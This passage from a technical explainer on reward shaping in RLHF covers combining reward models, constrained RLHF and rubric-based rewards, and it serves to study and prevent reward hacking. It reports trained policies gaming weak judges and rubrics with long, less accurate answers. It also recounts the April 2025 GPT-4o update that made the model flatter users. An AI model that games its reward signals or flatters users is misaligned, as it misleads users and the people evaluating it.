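Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, meaning that knowing someone finds the response helpful does not change the probability that they find it harmless. This can be true even if helpful responses are more harmful on average. The ranking in the example holds even without independence, because the chance of being good on both properties must lie between 80% and 90% for the balanced response and between 44% and 45% for the lopsided one. The assumption matters more with more properties. If ten properties each have a probability of 90%, the product is 35%, but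 the true chance of being good on all ten could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. If two reward models measure nearly the same thing, the sum also counts it twice.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weightings and reporting the best. A response won only if a larger reward model scored it above the SFT model's median on both properties. Summed log-sigmoid rewards did better with both PPO and best-of-n sampling. The advantage appeared even close to the SFT model, where there is little reward hacking, so they attribute it to a better balance between the properties. Further from the SFT model, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap widened. The test somewhat favours their method because the definition of a win closely matches the goal of the summed reward.

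In this method, the reference scores take the place of weights. The log-sigmoid's slope is 0.5 at the reference score and 0.05 three points above it, so an extra point on a property at its reference level counts about ten times as much as one on a property three points above. To emphasize helpfulness more in the PPO runs, the team raised the helpfulness reference score from the SFT model's median to its 75th percentile.

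Developers need to reset penalties when they add a transform. Suppose a team subtracts 3 points for padding from raw scores, then starts passing the scores through a sigmoid but still subtracts the 3 points afterwards. The sigmoid's range is only 1, so a good answer that the detector flags by mistake now scores lower than the worst unflagged answer. A penalty of half a point would be enough to keep every flagged response below the reference response, however inflated its score. Subtracting the 3 points before the sigmoid also avoids the problem.

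### Letting constraints set the weights

The log-sigmoid shifts weight between properties from one response to the next. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead adjust the weights as training proceeds. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They measured quality by averaging other automatic metrics of wording and diversity, without human ratings.

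When they trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which quality peaks the proxy point. The two rewards are correlated, so the best level for one depends on the other. They fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and used the rewards at its highest point as the targets, θ₁ and θ₂.

The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each average reward at its target:

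maximise over π, minimise over μ: −KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ μᵢ · (average rᵢ − θᵢ)

The multiplier μᵢ is the current weight on reward i. While the average reward is below its target, μᵢ rises and training pushes that reward up. Once the average passes its target, μᵢ falls and can become negative, which penalizes the policy for going further. The team limited the multipliers to between −1 and 1 because their updates were otherwise unstable.

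This version and a similar one that only required each reward to reach its target gave the best quality over five random seeds. Ordinary PPO did worse, even with the best of ten sets of weights, which took as many runs as the team had used to find the targets. PPO was also less stable when they trained three times as long. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each average reward, was unstable and did less well.

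With a single reward, the constraint only sets the KL coefficient. Dividing the expression by μ gives the standard objective with β = 1/μ. With several rewards, the constraints also set their relative weights, but in theory the final policy is still the optimum of some weighted sum. This saves developers from searching for the right weights and stops each reward at a sensible level, but it doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong responses. The targets also apply to averages, so a policy could meet a target by mixing exploits with poor answers.

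Finding the targets requires checks against an independent measure of quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues call ground-truth queries. Targets 10% too high led to overoptimisation, and targets 10% too low made quality level off early. Searching for the targets during a single run saved a lot of computation but still needed regular queries. The team tested this search only on these two rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model by plotting PPO runs against a gold model to find the proxy point. A team without a gold model would need human ratings or another trusted measure.

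### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case where a new mix of reward signals harmed ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

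OpenAI published two accounts of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on those ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither account gives the weights or the results of removing the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

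An example with invented numbers shows how testing each change alone can miss such an effect. Suppose a flattering reply earns 1 point less than a frank one under the primary reward, and each of three changes reduces that gap by 0.4 points. With any one change, the flattering reply still scores 0.6 points lower than the frank one, but with all three it scores 0.2 points higher.

OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argues that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. Using only thumbs-down ratings would not fully solve the problem, since people may also give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they dislike.

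Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new model. This was not independent evidence, because the trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

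OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also plans to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before launch. In its first account, it promised to revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

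### When named criteria are the whole reward

Developers can try to avoid these trade-offs by listing everything they want. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, a judge model determines which ones the response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. This makes the reward easy to inspect, but the policy gets no direct reward for qualities missing from the list.

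*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit was rejected by all three frontier models on an independent panel. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was giving full credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion.

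The gaps in the rubric caused problems even with the strong judge. With the medical rubrics, the panel of models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why.

| Quality, rated without a rubric | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
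| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. In response, the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation and that they ran each setting only once. They also told the judges in the comparison without a rubric to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which may have increased the preference for the original model. A preference for short, accurate answers is reasonable, though, and the rubrics gave it little weight.

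*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* mentions that developers can add criteria for known faults or revise the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric as written but ignore a new random selection of its criteria at each step. They score all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

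Averaged over many selections, dropping each criterion with probability f simply multiplies every response's advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, by 1 − f. The main difference is in the noise. If criterion k contributes dₖ to a response's advantage, the variance that dropout adds is

f(1 − f) · Σ dₖ²

Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1 and f is 0.5. The variance is 0.25 if the advantage comes entirely from one criterion and 0.025 if it comes equally from ten. The training signal is therefore noisier for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for an answer that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition but have not shown that it explains their results.

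They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then measured quality using a stronger Claude model and the full rubrics of two outside benchmarks. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
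| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks in medicine and raised them by about two points in science. It mainly slowed the decline afterwards, and the advantage lasted through two epochs. It did not stop the hacking, and in science the run with 50% dropout still fell 16 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse late results than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left to cover everything that matters.

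Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, which improved the results at every model size. Neither version adds missing criteria, so dropout can't fix the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

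### Four costs and how to measure them

Any shaping term can make the model worse at the intended objective, even when it reduces reward hacking. The benefit is usually easier to see than the harm because the team is already measuring what the term targets. For example, a team that adds a length penalty is already counting tokens.

**Shaping terms sometimes penalize good responses by mistake.** A detector may flag an honest answer, or a length penalty may lower the reward for instructions that need every step. Developers can measure this by collecting a few hundred responses approved by careful raters and calculating how much each term subtracts from them. The set should include answers that need to be long, justified disagreement with the user, and unusual but good approaches. Even a small penalty can matter. With β = 0.1, losing half a point divides a response's odds under the optimal policy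 by about 150.

The rate at which a judge wrongly denies credit should be calculated over the criteria that deserved credit. In the medical data of Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly denied credit on 6.8% of all criteria, a total that includes criteria the responses failed to meet. If 30% of the criteria deserved credit, the judge denied nearly a quarter of the credit due.

**The policy improves less than it could have.** Developers can test for this by repeating the run with the term at half strength and comparing the peaks of an independent measure. If the weaker setting gives a higher peak, the original was too strong. A drop in the proxy reward doesn't measure this cost, since Dynalize ended with a lower proxy reward and better benchmark scores. A single early comparison can also mislead. When Moskovitz and colleagues tested low targets, quality rose faster at first but later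 leveled off below the result with the correct targets.

**Responses become more alike.** A judge that reads one answer at a time can't detect that every answer has the same structure. Developers can sample 16 responses to each of 100 prompts, count the substantially different answers to each prompt, and look for openings and templates that recur across prompts. They should compare the results with those of an unshaped policy of similar quality as well as the SFT model, because reinforcement learning usually narrows a policy's output even without shaping.

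Yang and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when the policy's next token is less predictable. Late in the science runs, entropy averaged 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it. The unshaped policy had settled on templates of headings and placeholder lists. Entropy alone would not be enough for an acceptance test, because random changes in wording also raise it.

**The policy can exploit the new term.** It can satisfy a term without serving that term's purpose, so each term needs a second measure of whether the purpose is met. For a probe that detects sycophancy, developers could measure how often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They can also find some exploits before training by running best-of-n selection and reading the responses that the term favours most.

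Rules that adjust weights automatically have this weakness too. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. Late in training, it scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified rubric. They suggest that POW3R concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to game.

### Removing one term at a time

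Developers can find out which terms are worth keeping by comparing a run that uses all of them with runs that each leave one out. With four terms this takes six runs: one with all four, four with one term missing, and one with none. In the invented example of three changes that each favour flattery by 0.4 points, adding them singly to the old reward did not reveal the problem. Removing any one from the full set does, because flattery no longer gets the higher reward. With four such changes, flattery would win by 0.6 points and would still be ahead after one was removed. A team that sees a fault in the full run and in every run with one term missing should therefore try removing terms in pairs.

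Removing a term also changes the relative weight of the KL penalty, so developers should retune β or compare the runs at equal KL divergence. Repeating the full run with another random seed shows how large a difference chance can produce. If six full runs would take too much compute, best-of-64 selection under each combination can identify the terms that most need testing with full runs.

The measure used to choose between these runs must not overlap with any of the reward terms. For example, a team that rewards user ratings can't rely on a trial that counts those ratings. Wong and colleagues found that switching to a different judge model only partly solves the problem, so the team also needs tasks with known answers and careful human ratings.

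### Accepting or rejecting a shaped run

Developers should set the standards before they see the results, because with enough metrics almost any run will look good on some of them. A shaped run deserves acceptance if its chosen checkpoint meets all of these conditions:

- On an independent measure, it beats the SFT model and at least matches the best checkpoint of an unshaped run with a well-tuned β. If it only matches that checkpoint, the team should confirm that it needs the extra time to stop safely.
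- The independent measure has not started to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.
- Accuracy on tasks with known answers stays within a margin fixed in advance, and so do behaviours that the run was not meant to change, such as expressed confidence and agreement with users.
- Approved responses rarely lose reward, and diversity stays within its own fixed margin.
- Every term improves the independent measure or prevents a specific fault in the removal test. Developers should drop any term that does neither.
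- People who have used the model at length have no unexplained objection. If testers feel that something is wrong and no metric confirms it, the team should investigate before release.

The margins determine how much testing is needed. In a direct comparison of two policies on 500 prompts, the uncertainty in the win rate is about 4 points either way, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 prompts. If a rare fault doesn't appear in 500 independent responses, its true rate could still be about 0.6%. A serious fault at that rate would affect many people in a product like ChatGPT, so the team needs tests that deliberately try to provoke it.

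These conditions would have stopped the GPT-4o update when testers objected, or earlier if the team had measured agreement with users. The medical run with the strong judge fails them because its responses became less accurate and the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the original model. The science run with 50% dropout fails at step 600, where quality is far below its peak, but its checkpoint from around step 200 would be a reasonable candidate for the remaining tests.
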